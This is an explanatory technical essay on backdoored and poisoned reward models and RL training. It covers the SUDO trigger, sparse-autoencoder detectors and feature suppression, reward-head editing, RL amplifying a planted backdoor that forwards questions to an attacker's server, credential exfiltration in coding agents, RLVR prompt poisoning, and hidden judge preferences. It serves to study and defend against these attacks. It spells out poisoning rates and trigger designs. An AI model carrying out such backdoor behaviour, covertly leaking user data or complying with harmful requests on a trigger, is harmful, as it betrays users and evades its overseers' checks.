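The researchers trained their SAE on layer 12, a middle layer, using about 16 million tokens of Anthropic's conversations. Those conversations don't contain SUDO, so the SAE presumably learned its features without seeing the trigger. It was a gated SAE, a variant that computes separately whether a feature is on and how strong it is.

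### How the detector works

The detector compares the two responses in a pair. It averages each feature's activation over the tokens of each response, then takes the size of the difference:

dⱼ = |zⱼ(a) − zⱼ(b)|.

A small classifier with one hidden layer takes all 16,384 differences and estimates the probability that something has flipped the ranking. The examples were pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly, with and without the SUDO that flipped their ranking. The researchers trained the classifier on 70 percent of these examples and tested it on the rest.

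Here is a toy version with four features, where *a* is a refusal and *b* a harmful answer:

| Feature | *a*, plain | *b*, plain | *a*, with trigger | *b*, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Harmful detail | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Trigger present | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful detail after trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Suppose the later layers compute the reward as

(refusal − harmful detail) × (1 − 2 × trigger present).

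The plain rewards are then 1.2 and −0.4, as in the earlier example, and the trigger changes them to −1.2 and 0.4. The "trigger present" feature causes the whole reversal, but it is equally active in both responses, so its difference is zero and the detector can't use it. The detector has to rely on the last feature, which has no effect on the reward.

In real models, too, the features that detect a trigger can differ from those that control the response. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied language models that switch from English to French or German after a three-word trigger. Some features in the attention layers of the 8-billion-parameter model identified the French trigger perfectly, but turning them off did not stop the model from switching to French. Suppressing features in the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, did stop it.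 In the best run, the share of triggered prompts that the model continued in French fell from 82 to 3 percent.

### Is the gap between 92.7 and 54.3 percent real?

The SUDO detector was 92.7 percent accurate on the harmlessness pairs, while the same classifier trained on raw activations was 54.3 percent accurate, little better than guessing. The gap was much smaller on TruthfulQA, where the accuracies were 99.3 and 88.7 percent, respectively.

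Other research casts doubt on whether SAE features are usually so much better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers on SAE features with classifiers on raw activations for 113 tasks. Adding the SAE classifiers to the available methods did not consistently improve results, even when data was scarce or labels were wrong. SAEs initially looked promising for information spread over several tokens, but simple alternatives, once improved, did about as well.

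The SUDO comparison may disadvantage the raw activations in a similar way. The SAE encodes each token before averaging, so a feature strongly active on a few tokens still shows up in the average. The raw baseline averages the activations first, which can obscure the same signal. A fairer baseline would also process each token before averaging.

The result for one of the paper's additional baselines also looks odd. A classifier on compressed raw activations was 34.5 percent accurate at detecting SUDO, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so it must have learned a pattern that was reversed in the test data. This could happen if the split put a plain pair in the training data and its triggered twin in the test data, or the reverse. The twins contain the same responses but have opposite labels, so a classifier that recognized the responses would give the wrong answer. Such a split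 would hurt raw activations most if SUDO barely changes them. Keeping twins on the same side of the split would show whether this was the cause.

None of this undermines the 92.7 percent accuracy, but a detector that accurate can still raise mostly false alarms when the trigger is rare. If one pair in a thousand contained SUDO and the detector made errors equally often on both kinds of pair, it would raise nearly 80 false alarms for each real detection. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more triggers.

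### Suppressing features or correcting the score

For the first repair, the researchers selected the 200 features whose average activation increased most from plain responses to those with the SUDO trigger. Unlike the detector, this method can find a feature that is equally active in both responses. In the toy example, "trigger present" rises by 1 and "harmful detail after trigger" by an average of 0.45.

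The repair then replaces the layer-12 activations with

ĥ + Σ (η − 1) zⱼwⱼ,

where the sum runs over the selected features, wⱼ is the direction of feature j, and η sets what remains of it. The researchers used η = −0.001, which in effect switches the features off. In the toy example, this changes "trigger present" from 1 to −0.001, and the later layers compute rewards of 1.202 and −0.401, almost exactly the plain ones.

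The other repair leaves the network alone and adds a correction to its score:

c(y) = w · LayerNorm(z(y)) + b.

LayerNorm rescales the features, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. For each triggered pair, the loss is max(0, 1 − corrected margin), so training pushes the corrected margin to at least 1. For plain pairs, the loss penalizes the squared corrections to keep them small.

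The table gives results in percent. "Restored" is the share of flipped pairs that the repaired model ranks correctly again, and "kept" is the share of correct rankings on plain prompts that remain correct after the repair. Raw steering, in the first row, subtracts the average difference between triggered and plain activations and doesn't use an SAE.

| Repair | Harmlessness: restored | Harmlessness: kept | TruthfulQA: restored | TruthfulQA: kept |
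|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw steering | 0.8 | 98.1 | 2.0 | 90.0 |
| Suppressing 200 random features | 14.1 | 95.8 | not reported | not reported |
| Suppressing the 200 selected features | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| Learned correction on raw activations | 14.0 | 96.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Learned correction on SAE features | 21.3 | 97.7 | 91.5 | 99.5 |

Rebuilding the activations loses information, which alone might have disrupted the backdoor. Suppressing random features controls for this because it involves the same rebuilding. It restored only 14.1 percent, so most of the success comes from choosing the right features.

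The researchers say suppressing features works well against SUDO because a trigger activates a concentrated set of them, whereas rewording causes smaller changes in many. The controls support this explanation. Against rewording, suppressing the selected features restored 35.4 percent of flipped pairs and suppressing random ones restored 34.8 percent, so the selection made almost no difference.

They don't explain why the learned correction did so badly on the harmlessness pairs, but its formula suggests a reason. Apart from the rescaling, the correction is a weighted sum of features. A weight on "trigger present" adds the same amount to both responses and cancels out of the margin. A weight on "refusal" also changes the scores on plain prompts, which training penalizes. The correction therefore needs features that combine the trigger with the content of the response, like the last one in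 the toy example. A weight of −2.9 on that feature would raise the toy margin from −1.6 to about 1. If the SAE has few such features, the correction can do little to restore the margin. Suppression doesn't need them because the later layers still compare the responses.

TruthfulQA may have been easier because its correct answers come from the data set and its wrong answers come from language models. A correction could favour the style of the correct answers on every prompt without lowering accuracy on plain pairs.

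### What suppression costs

After suppression, the model misranked 4.4 percent of the plain harmlessness pairs it had previously ranked correctly. This would lower clean accuracy by about 3 points, unless suppression also corrected some of the model's mistakes. On *RewardBench 2*, which covers other skills, accuracy fell only from 41.8 to 41.3 percent.

That small loss offers limited reassurance because this old model was already weak on the benchmark. Suppressing the features linked to rewording also barely changed its accuracy (41.2 percent). In the much stronger Skywork-Qwen-4B, suppressing that model's own rewording features cut accuracy from 83.0 to 59.6 percent. Nobody has tested how much accuracy a current reward model would lose from suppressing a trigger's features.

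### Both methods had already seen the trigger

The researchers trained the detector, selected the 200 features and learned the correction with pairs that contained SUDO, then tested all three on other pairs that contained SUDO. The methods generalized to new prompts and responses, but the researchers tested only one poisoned model and one string. The results don't show that the methods would find or repair a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

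A developer who knows the trigger can more simply delete it from every prompt, which restores the original rankings and doesn't affect prompts without it. Suppression would be more useful for a trigger that covers many strings, such as the date triggers in *PoisonBench*, which also worked for years that never appeared in training. Suppressing features selected with one year might remove the effect of the others, but the researchers tested only SUDO.

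They did test their methods on new alterations, though in Skywork-Llama-8B, which has no known backdoor. They wrote new warnings and endorsements with different wording, and had Claude do the rewording in place of GPT-4o:

| Alteration | Detector's accuracy (%) | AUC | Restored by suppression (%) | Restored by correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases, familiar | 93.9 | 0.984 | 25.2 | 81.3 |
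| Phrases, new | 83.1 | 0.975 | 30.7 | 68.7 |
| Rewording by GPT-4o | 94.6 | 0.988 | 29.5 | 20.5 |
| Rewording by Claude | 72.5 | 0.896 | 17.8 | 17.8 |

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the detector's threshold. On the new phrases, the detector still scored altered pairs above plain ones almost as reliably as before (AUC 0.975), but the old threshold separated them less well. With Claude's rewording, the ranking itself got worse. Both tests are easier than finding a new trigger would be, because new warnings still mean that a response is bad and may well activate some of the same features, while two arbitrary trigger strings need not have anything in common.

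In another experiment, the researchers trained a single detector for the SUDO model on a mixture of all three kinds of alteration. It was 93.6 percent accurate without needing the kind of alteration to be specified, but the training mixture included SUDO.

The paper's limitations section says that developers can simulate the alterations themselves, without access to real attacks. That is true of rewording and stock phrases, which anyone can write, and of formatting, as Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *SteerRM*. They made 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one formatted in Markdown and the other plain, and found the 10 features that responded most consistently to the formatting. Zeroing these features in six reward models raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on test pairs where style favours the worse response. The same approach might help against a planted preference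 for bold text or lists, though they did not test one. Developers can't use it to simulate a secret string that only the attacker knows.

### What a test with an unknown trigger would require

The easiest test requires no new model. The researchers could select features in the SUDO model using only phrases and rewording, suppress those features, and then add SUDO. If this restored many rankings, the three alterations would have to share a mechanism. If it didn't, an auditor would need to find the trigger before using these repairs.

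A proper test of a detector would need many poisoned reward models with different triggers, including ordinary sentences, and a clean counterpart for each to measure false alarms. The person running the detector should not know the triggers or which models contain them. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built such a collection for language models in *ToxScreen*, with roughly 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and matched clean controls. Their defender has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean model for comparison.

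The method that worked best simply added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, to about 150 prompts and ranked these candidates by attack success rate. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack and in the top three in 17. Searches that used gradients to construct a string never recovered the trigger and found general jailbreaks instead. The ranking test was easier than a real search because the candidates always included the trigger. A real defender could test every token in LLaMA-2's 32,000-token vocabulary, but covering two-token triggers would mean testing about a billion strings.

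High-scoring tokens were often false alarms. In one Qwen3-4B model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97 percent of the random candidates also produced the attacker's answer. Hughes and colleagues could remove many of these false alarms by measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the link between the model's weights and the behaviour in question.

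The same search would be easier to run on a reward model, because scoring a response takes much less computation than writing one. With 24,000 candidates and 150 pairs of responses, the search would take about 7.2 million scores. An auditor could then use the best candidates to choose which features to suppress, and run everything again on a clean model.

An SAE trained without the trigger may miss the features that carry the trigger's signal. Antoun and colleagues tested such an SAE on their language-switching models. At layer 15, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, without suppressing any features, reduced triggered switching to 16 percent of prompts for French and to zero for German in the runs with the strongest language features. The SAE had evidently failed to capture the trigger's signal, so there was little left to suppress. At layer 26, more of the signal survived,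 and suppressing features lowered switching from 75 to 39 percent for French and from 92 to 39 percent for German, but they had used triggered prompts to choose those features.

### Finding suspicious labels with SAE features

Another use of SAEs is to check the comparisons before training the final reward model. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then looked for features that differed between preferred and rejected responses. With P for a feature's total activation over the preferred responses and R for its total over the rejected ones, they gave it the score

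s = (P − R) / (P + R + C),

where the constant C keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o read examples of the top features, and they kept the 32 that it rated most relevant to safety. A comparison then scores highly if the preferred response activates the "safe" features much more, and the "unsafe" ones much less, than the rejected response.

They first used the scores in an attack that swapped the labels of the highest-scoring comparisons. The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's results after the swaps, in percent, on the safety and chat parts of the first version of RewardBench. For comparison, they also swapped labels chosen at random or by the largest reward margin. The latter is close to the selection Pathmanathan and colleagues used against DPO.

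| Labels swapped | How they chose them | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | Random | 93.2 | 91.9 |
| 0.5% | Reward margin | 89.9 | 88.8 |
| 0.5% | SAE features | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 5% | Random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| 5% | Reward margin | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| 5% | SAE features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

With the SAE features, the attack damaged safety most and left chat intact. But the attack used no trigger, so the damage appears on ordinary prompts and a safety benchmark reveals it.

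To clean the data, they removed the lowest-scoring comparisons. Removing 4 percent worked best, raising safety from 92.3 to 94.2 percent in the smaller model and from 94.9 to 96.5 percent in the larger one. Removing other amounts raised safety by about half a point to a point. These improvements are small, and the data had not been deliberately poisoned.

The method might still work against SUDO, and it wouldn't require knowing the trigger. Comparisons with swapped labels should get low scores, except for the many pairs in Anthropic's data whose two responses are about equally harmless. An attacker who swaps labels only on close comparisons, as in Wang and colleagues' "How" experiment, would be even harder to catch.

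Removing only some of the poisoned data may do little to weaken the backdoor. In the 7B SUDO model, 212 poisoned comparisons lowered triggered accuracy about as much as 425 did, so a filter that removed half of the larger set would probably leave the backdoor about as strong.

### Editing the reward head

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, change only the reward head, the small last layer, which computes the reward as w · h from its weights w and the final activations h. For each kind of error they want to fix, they collect pairs in which the reward model prefers a flawed response to a good one. The average difference in final activations between the flawed and the good responses gives a direction v, scaled to length 1. With a single direction, the new weights are

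w′ = w − α(w · v)v.

When α = 1, the reward no longer depends on v, and a larger α reverses v's influence. If there are several kinds of error, the method removes all their directions together.

They tried this on eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The errors included invented authority and missing caveats in legal answers. They report that the share of pairs ranked correctly rose by an average of 21.1 points on the kinds of error they targeted, but the results in the main table average to a gain of 24. The edit worked better than fine-tuning on similar examples. They also report that performance on the other kinds of error improved in all eight models, but the table shows small declines in three.

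Liu and colleagues did not test the edit on a backdoor. Whether it could remove one depends on how the trigger changes the final activations. Suppose good and bad responses differ along one direction, giving a margin of 1.6, and SUDO reverses that difference, giving −1.6. The triggered errors then lie along the same direction the model uses for its correct rankings, so no value of α makes both the triggered and plain rankings correct. Editing with α = 1 reduces both margins to zero, and α = 2 corrects the triggered ranking but reverses the plain one.

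Suppose SUDO instead leaves the original difference in place but adds −2.7 along a separate direction. The triggered margin is then 1.6 − 2.7 = −1.1, and removing that direction would restore the margin to 1.6 without affecting plain prompts.

Searching for features with a large direct effect on the score might also miss the trigger. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, measures this effect by multiplying the reward head's weights by the feature's direction. A feature that acts only by causing later layers to reverse the ranking could have a direct effect of zero. Comparing the final activations of the same pairs with and without SUDO would show how the published model reverses the ranking and whether editing its reward head could work.

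## When the reward is correct and the trained model still goes wrong

Repairing a poisoned reward model restores correct scores, but that doesn't guarantee a safe policy. In three studies from 2026, nobody tampered with the rewards, yet reinforcement learning strengthened a planted backdoor in one, created a new backdoor in another, and passed on a judge's hidden preference in the third.

### A backdoor that earns its reward

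*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, from November 2026, studies a backdoor that makes a model better at its task. The attacker poisons the fine-tuning data so that the model sometimes forwards a question to the attacker's server and uses the reply in its answer. The attacker has no access to the reinforcement learning that follows, which uses clean questions and rewards correct answers. But the server returns correct answers, so forwarding a question earns more reward than answering it without help, and the attacker can read every forwarded question.

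After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server on 0 to 0.2 percent of prompts. After ordinary reinforcement learning, they contacted it on 40 to 98 percent of prompts like those in training and on 13 to 30 percent of held-out questions from other data sets.

Such a rare behaviour could take over because of how GRPO adjusts rewards. If a share p of the responses to a question earn 1 and the rest earn 0, the adjustment gives each successful response

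√((1 − p) / p).

The Qwen runs used four responses per question. If the model fails a hard question three times and contacts the server once, the response that contacts the server gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, so training strongly favours contacting the server. In the main Qwen run, the reported rate of contact stayed at zero for 144 steps, then climbed to nearly 100 percent by step 300. The model must have made a few calls that the reported rate missed, because the researchers could already measure the advantage of those calls around step 80.

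To a developer, this would look like progress. In another Qwen run, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44 to 97 percent as the share of responses that used the server rose from 2 to 97 percent. But when the researchers planted a weaker version of the backdoor, 600 steps of the same training did not strengthen it.

A trigger makes the behaviour harder to notice, but some triggers leak, meaning that the behaviour also appears without them. The researchers tried nine phrases in separately poisoned copies of Qwen3-8B, before any reinforcement learning. Short medical phrases leaked more than phrases that resembled part of a prompt template. When the medical phrases were absent, the behaviour still appeared on 28 or 29 percent of prompts, compared with 32 percent in a model poisoned without any trigger. The researchers suspect that length matters more than rarity, since the medical phrases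 were rare in ordinary text and still leaked.

The main test used as its trigger an instruction that already appears in public multiple-choice data sets, so clean training data would contain it without the attacker's help. In Qwen, the rate on held-out prompts rose during reinforcement learning from about 1 to 30 percent with the trigger and stayed at zero without it. In Claude Haiku 4.5, it reached 73 percent with the trigger and about 7 percent without it.

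The server's replies can also change how a model behaves when it doesn't contact the server. In one experiment, each reply included a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer, and Qwen learned to copy it along with the correct answer. It mentioned the brand on 68 percent of held-out questions, up from 7 percent. When the replies contained insecure code instead, the share of Qwen's own programs with that flaw rose from 6 to 72 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the brand recommendation, so safety training blocked that part of the attack.

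Automated auditors did badly. The researchers asked a Claude Haiku model to look for unauthorized external actions in a 1 percent sample of training responses and refined its instructions several times. Only one of its 22 flags was correct, a precision of 4.5 percent. The researchers don't report how many calls it missed. Llama Guard 3, a filter for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 responses, none of which involved the server. The attack requires network access during training, so blocking outside connections or logging where they go would be simpler and ought to work better.

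### Why some backdoors fade and others grow

In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean reinforcement learning had the opposite effect, and a backdoor planted during fine-tuning almost stopped working. They describe it as deactivated, not eliminated, because it did work when they also poisoned the reward model. Whether a backdoor fades or grows probably depends on what the later training rewards. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made coding models send out a file of credentials when a certain comment appeared in the code.

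| Planted behaviour | What later training rewarded | Attack success before (%) | Attack success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | Harmless answers to similar requests | over 90 | near 0 |
| Sending out credentials (7B model) | Fixing software faults | 20 | 20 |
| Contacting a server (Qwen3-8B) | Correct answers, which the server supplied | 0–0.2 | nearly 100 in training, about 20 on held-out questions |

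Clean fine-tuning had already reduced the rate from 100 percent to the 20 percent in the second row. It left rates of 8 percent in the 3-billion-parameter model and 7 percent in the 30-billion-parameter model, and reinforcement learning changed these by only one point. In one variant of the test, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent, but this could be chance because each test used 100 prompts.

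An attacker can also make a backdoor more likely to survive the developer's training. Zhan and colleagues did this by refining the backdoor in the 7B model, without access to the developer's data. The refined backdoor worked on 74 percent of triggered prompts after fine-tuning and 76 percent after reinforcement learning.

A weak effect before later training therefore gives little reassurance, and neither does a test on one batch of data. Clarke and colleagues, whose model learned to answer "Michael" in German only after they added clean examples, found a similar effect with misbehaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 responses that gamed a scoring rule, under a system prompt that asked for this behaviour. With this prompt in place, 6.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 percent before training. They then replaced four-fifths of the examples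 with ordinary answers under an ordinary prompt, leaving about 194 poisoned examples, and the rate under the special prompt rose to 15.7 percent. Under the ordinary prompt it was only 4.5 percent, so a test without the special prompt would have missed the change.

Their explanation takes the form of a simple regression model. With P poisoned and N clean examples, the share of the trait that appears after the trigger is

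L = 1 / (1 + k/P + k/(h + qN)).

Here q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants h and k set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With P = 5,000 and illustrative constants of h = 50 and k = 1,500, L is 3 percent without clean data. It rises to 76 percent with 100,000 closely matching clean examples, but stays at 3 percent if those examples are unrelated. The formula is only a sketch. It doesn't explain why enough poison sometimes works without clean data, and in the experiment on gamed scoring rules, general instruction data also raised the rate slightly, to 9.7 percent.

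### An intact checker and 200 poisoned prompts

A developer might hope to avoid poisoned rewards by training on problems whose answers a program can check. Poisoned prompts can still do harm, as Guo, Shi and colleagues showed in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026). (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

They added 200 poisoned prompts to sets of roughly 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science or programming, and did not change the checker. Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request, under long instructions that served as the trigger. The prompt led the model either to answer both parts or to refuse and stop. The checker graded only the answer to the ordinary problem, and it graded every answer correctly. A refusal left that problem unanswered and earned nothing, while a response that complied with the harmful request and also solved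 the problem earned the full reward.

If only one of eight responses to a prompt complies and solves the problem, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65. If all eight refuse, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The attack therefore needs a model that already complies occasionally. Guo and colleagues found that safety-trained models do comply if sampled often enough. They also chose prompts on which other models gave mixed results. Without that selection, the attack success rate fell by 16 to 19 points on three benchmarks.

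The table shows attack success with the trigger present, in percent, averaged over the three kinds of problem.

| Model | Before training | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.1 | 13.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 15.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1 | 11.0 | 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6 | 25.8 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9.0 | 11.2 | 75.0 |

Clean training hardly changes the response to the trigger, so the poisoned prompts must have caused the rise. Without the trigger, the models' safety scores stayed within 0.6 points of those of cleanly trained models, and accuracy on ordinary problems didn't fall.

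According to the abstract, poisoning less than 2 percent of the data lowered safety performance by an average of 73 percent when the trigger was present. Both figures need some adjustment. For mathematics, the 200 poisoned prompts were about 2.4 percent of the data. The average attack success rate rose from 14 to 69 percent, so the share of safe responses fell from 86 to 31 percent, a relative drop of 64 percent. The effect was also smaller on a stricter scale that rates how harmful each answer is. On three benchmarks, the 7B Qwen model's scores with the trigger rose from 9–14 to 31–43.

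The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share of the data, since 200 worked about equally well in data sets of different sizes. Souly and colleagues had found the same for poisoned documents. In a comparison of training methods, poisoning human preferences was the hardest way to plant the backdoor. This is consistent with the SUDO experiment, where PPO needed a poisoning rate of 5 percent.

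Defences designed for fine-tuned backdoors offered little protection against one planted through reinforcement learning. In the 3B model, two of these defences cut a fine-tuned backdoor's success rate from 79 percent to 29 and 24 percent, but cut the reinforcement learning backdoor's rate only from 69 percent to 57 and 61 percent. Guo and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changes the model's decisions more deeply than imitation does. The attack is much more vulnerable to a search of the training data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that its long trigger is easier to detect than a short one. A filter for harmful requests should also notice any that are mixed in with mathematics problems.

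### A preference hidden in a judge's scores

Filtering the data would not help if the unwanted influence came from the scores alone. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that it loved cats, lions or pandas, then used it as a judge to choose between lists of numbers written by a neutral copy. Training the neutral copy on those choices raised its preference for the animal, and training it on the reversed choices lowered that preference, though the effect for pandas was weak. They based each choice on the difference between the judge's scores with and without the instruction, which isolates the hidden preference, whereas an ordinary judge's scores also reflect everything else it responds to.

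*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used the judge's full scores instead. The students, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. Each judge was a copy of the student model that had been instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. It scored each list by its log-probability, and the student trained on these scores with GRPO for 80 steps. Each run was paired with another whose judge preferred a different animal, so any change common to both would cancel out.

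The experiment measured the student's log-odds between the two animals' names on 40 questions. The transfer, S, is half the difference between the two runs' changes in those log-odds. The experiment covered 48 combinations of student, judge type, list type and animal pair. The analysis excluded two of them because the student rarely wrote valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal, at a false-discovery rate of 5 percent.

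The effects were small, with S between about 0.01 and 0.08. An S of 0.035 would turn an even choice between two animals into 50.9 percent after training with one judge and 49.1 percent after training with the other. When Kim and Choi sampled actual answers in 12 of the combinations, choices moved towards the judge's animal in two, but these shifts were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

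To a first approximation, each training step changes S in proportion to the sum of d × k over all the lists. For each list, d is half the difference between the two judges' adjusted scores, and k measures how much making that list more likely raises the student's preference for the first animal. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Those biases reached the student only if making the favoured lists more likely also shifted its preference between the animals.

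Kim and Choi tried several ways to stop the transfer. Training both students on the mean of the two judges' scores eliminated it, lowering S by 0.107 and 0.084 in the two combinations they tested, although the students' overall behaviour changed as much as before. This identifies the cause, but it isn't a practical defence, because a developer would need a second judge with a matching preference for something else. Replacing scores with ranks made no detectable difference, and transfer persisted when they subtracted the score of a neutral copy. Judges from the other model family, or with 8 billion parameters, produced no established transfer in any combination, although this doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

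Judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers also influenced their students. At the end of training, six of 12 combinations showed transfer, but in two of them the student moved away from the judge's trait. The students' implied choices between such traits and their opposites shifted towards the judge's by at most one percentage point. The risk to larger models is hard to estimate from these results, especially since a judge's written grade from 1 to 5 conveys much less about each response than a log-probability does.

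### Where a team has to rely on others

Annotators are the easiest outsiders to check, because the developer can see their labels. Having one person write a prompt and another rank the responses would block the SUDO attack. A search for repeated strings would find SUDO but might miss a trigger that is an ordinary sentence. Measuring accuracy on test pairs without triggers would reveal neither.

Testing each supplier's data separately can also mislead. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned up to 4 percent of the refusal examples used to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B, and the backdoor appeared to be gone after a clean round of DPO, with an attack success rate of zero. But when they poisoned 0.5 percent of the refusal examples and 1 percent of the DPO comparisons, the attack succeeded on every triggered prompt. Poisoning 1.5 percent of the comparisons alone raised the success rate to 93 percent, so the supplier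 of the comparisons had more power than the supplier of the refusal examples. A developer needs to test the finished model, using prompts that include the trigger, to detect the backdoor.

A team that downloads a reward model usually has even less to inspect, because it gets the weights but often not the training data. Benchmarks would miss a trigger. Trying a suspicious string on several unrelated reward models can help show whether someone planted it, but the team has to suspect the string first. The methods for reading triggers from weights need the base model, and their inventors tested them on language models. Detectors based on internal features worked on SUDO after training on examples of it. More training on clean comparisons might weaken a backdoor, but Zhan and colleagues' results for downloaded language models suggest that some of it would remain.

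The right check for a judge depends on the problem. Averaging two judges' weights nearly eliminated a planted trigger's effect on single grades, though not on pairwise verdicts. Comparing early and late responses exposed every policy that had learned to exploit a planted bonus. Neither check is likely to catch a hidden preference like those in Kim and Choi's experiments, where a reader would not recognize any trace of the trait in the student's lists. Choosing a judge from a different model family is a better precaution against such preferences. Kim and Choi also propose measuring, before training, whether a judge's scores would push the student towards a given trait. In the experiments with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the three combinations with the weakest alignment between scores and student showed no transfer. But the method can only detect traits that the developer names in advance.

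A training platform handles the data, the reward model and the policy, so it can tamper with any of them. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, simulated a platform that finds comparisons about hate speech and swaps their labels. A quarter of the 6,192 comparisons in their data were on that subject. Swapping a quarter of those, or about 390, lowered one small reward model's accuracy from 65.7 to 63.7 percent and another's from 66.7 to 65.6 percent. A customer would have little reason to suspect tampering from these figures, and inspecting the original data wouldn't help because the platform alters only its own copy.

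Scoring the trained policies' responses with a clean reward model revealed a change, even when the platform had swapped only a quarter of the relevant labels. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the size of the shift varied between policies. A customer using this check would have to train the clean reward model outside the platform. The check worked because the attack had no trigger. If a platform planted one, the policy's responses to ordinary test prompts could still receive normal scores from the same reward model.
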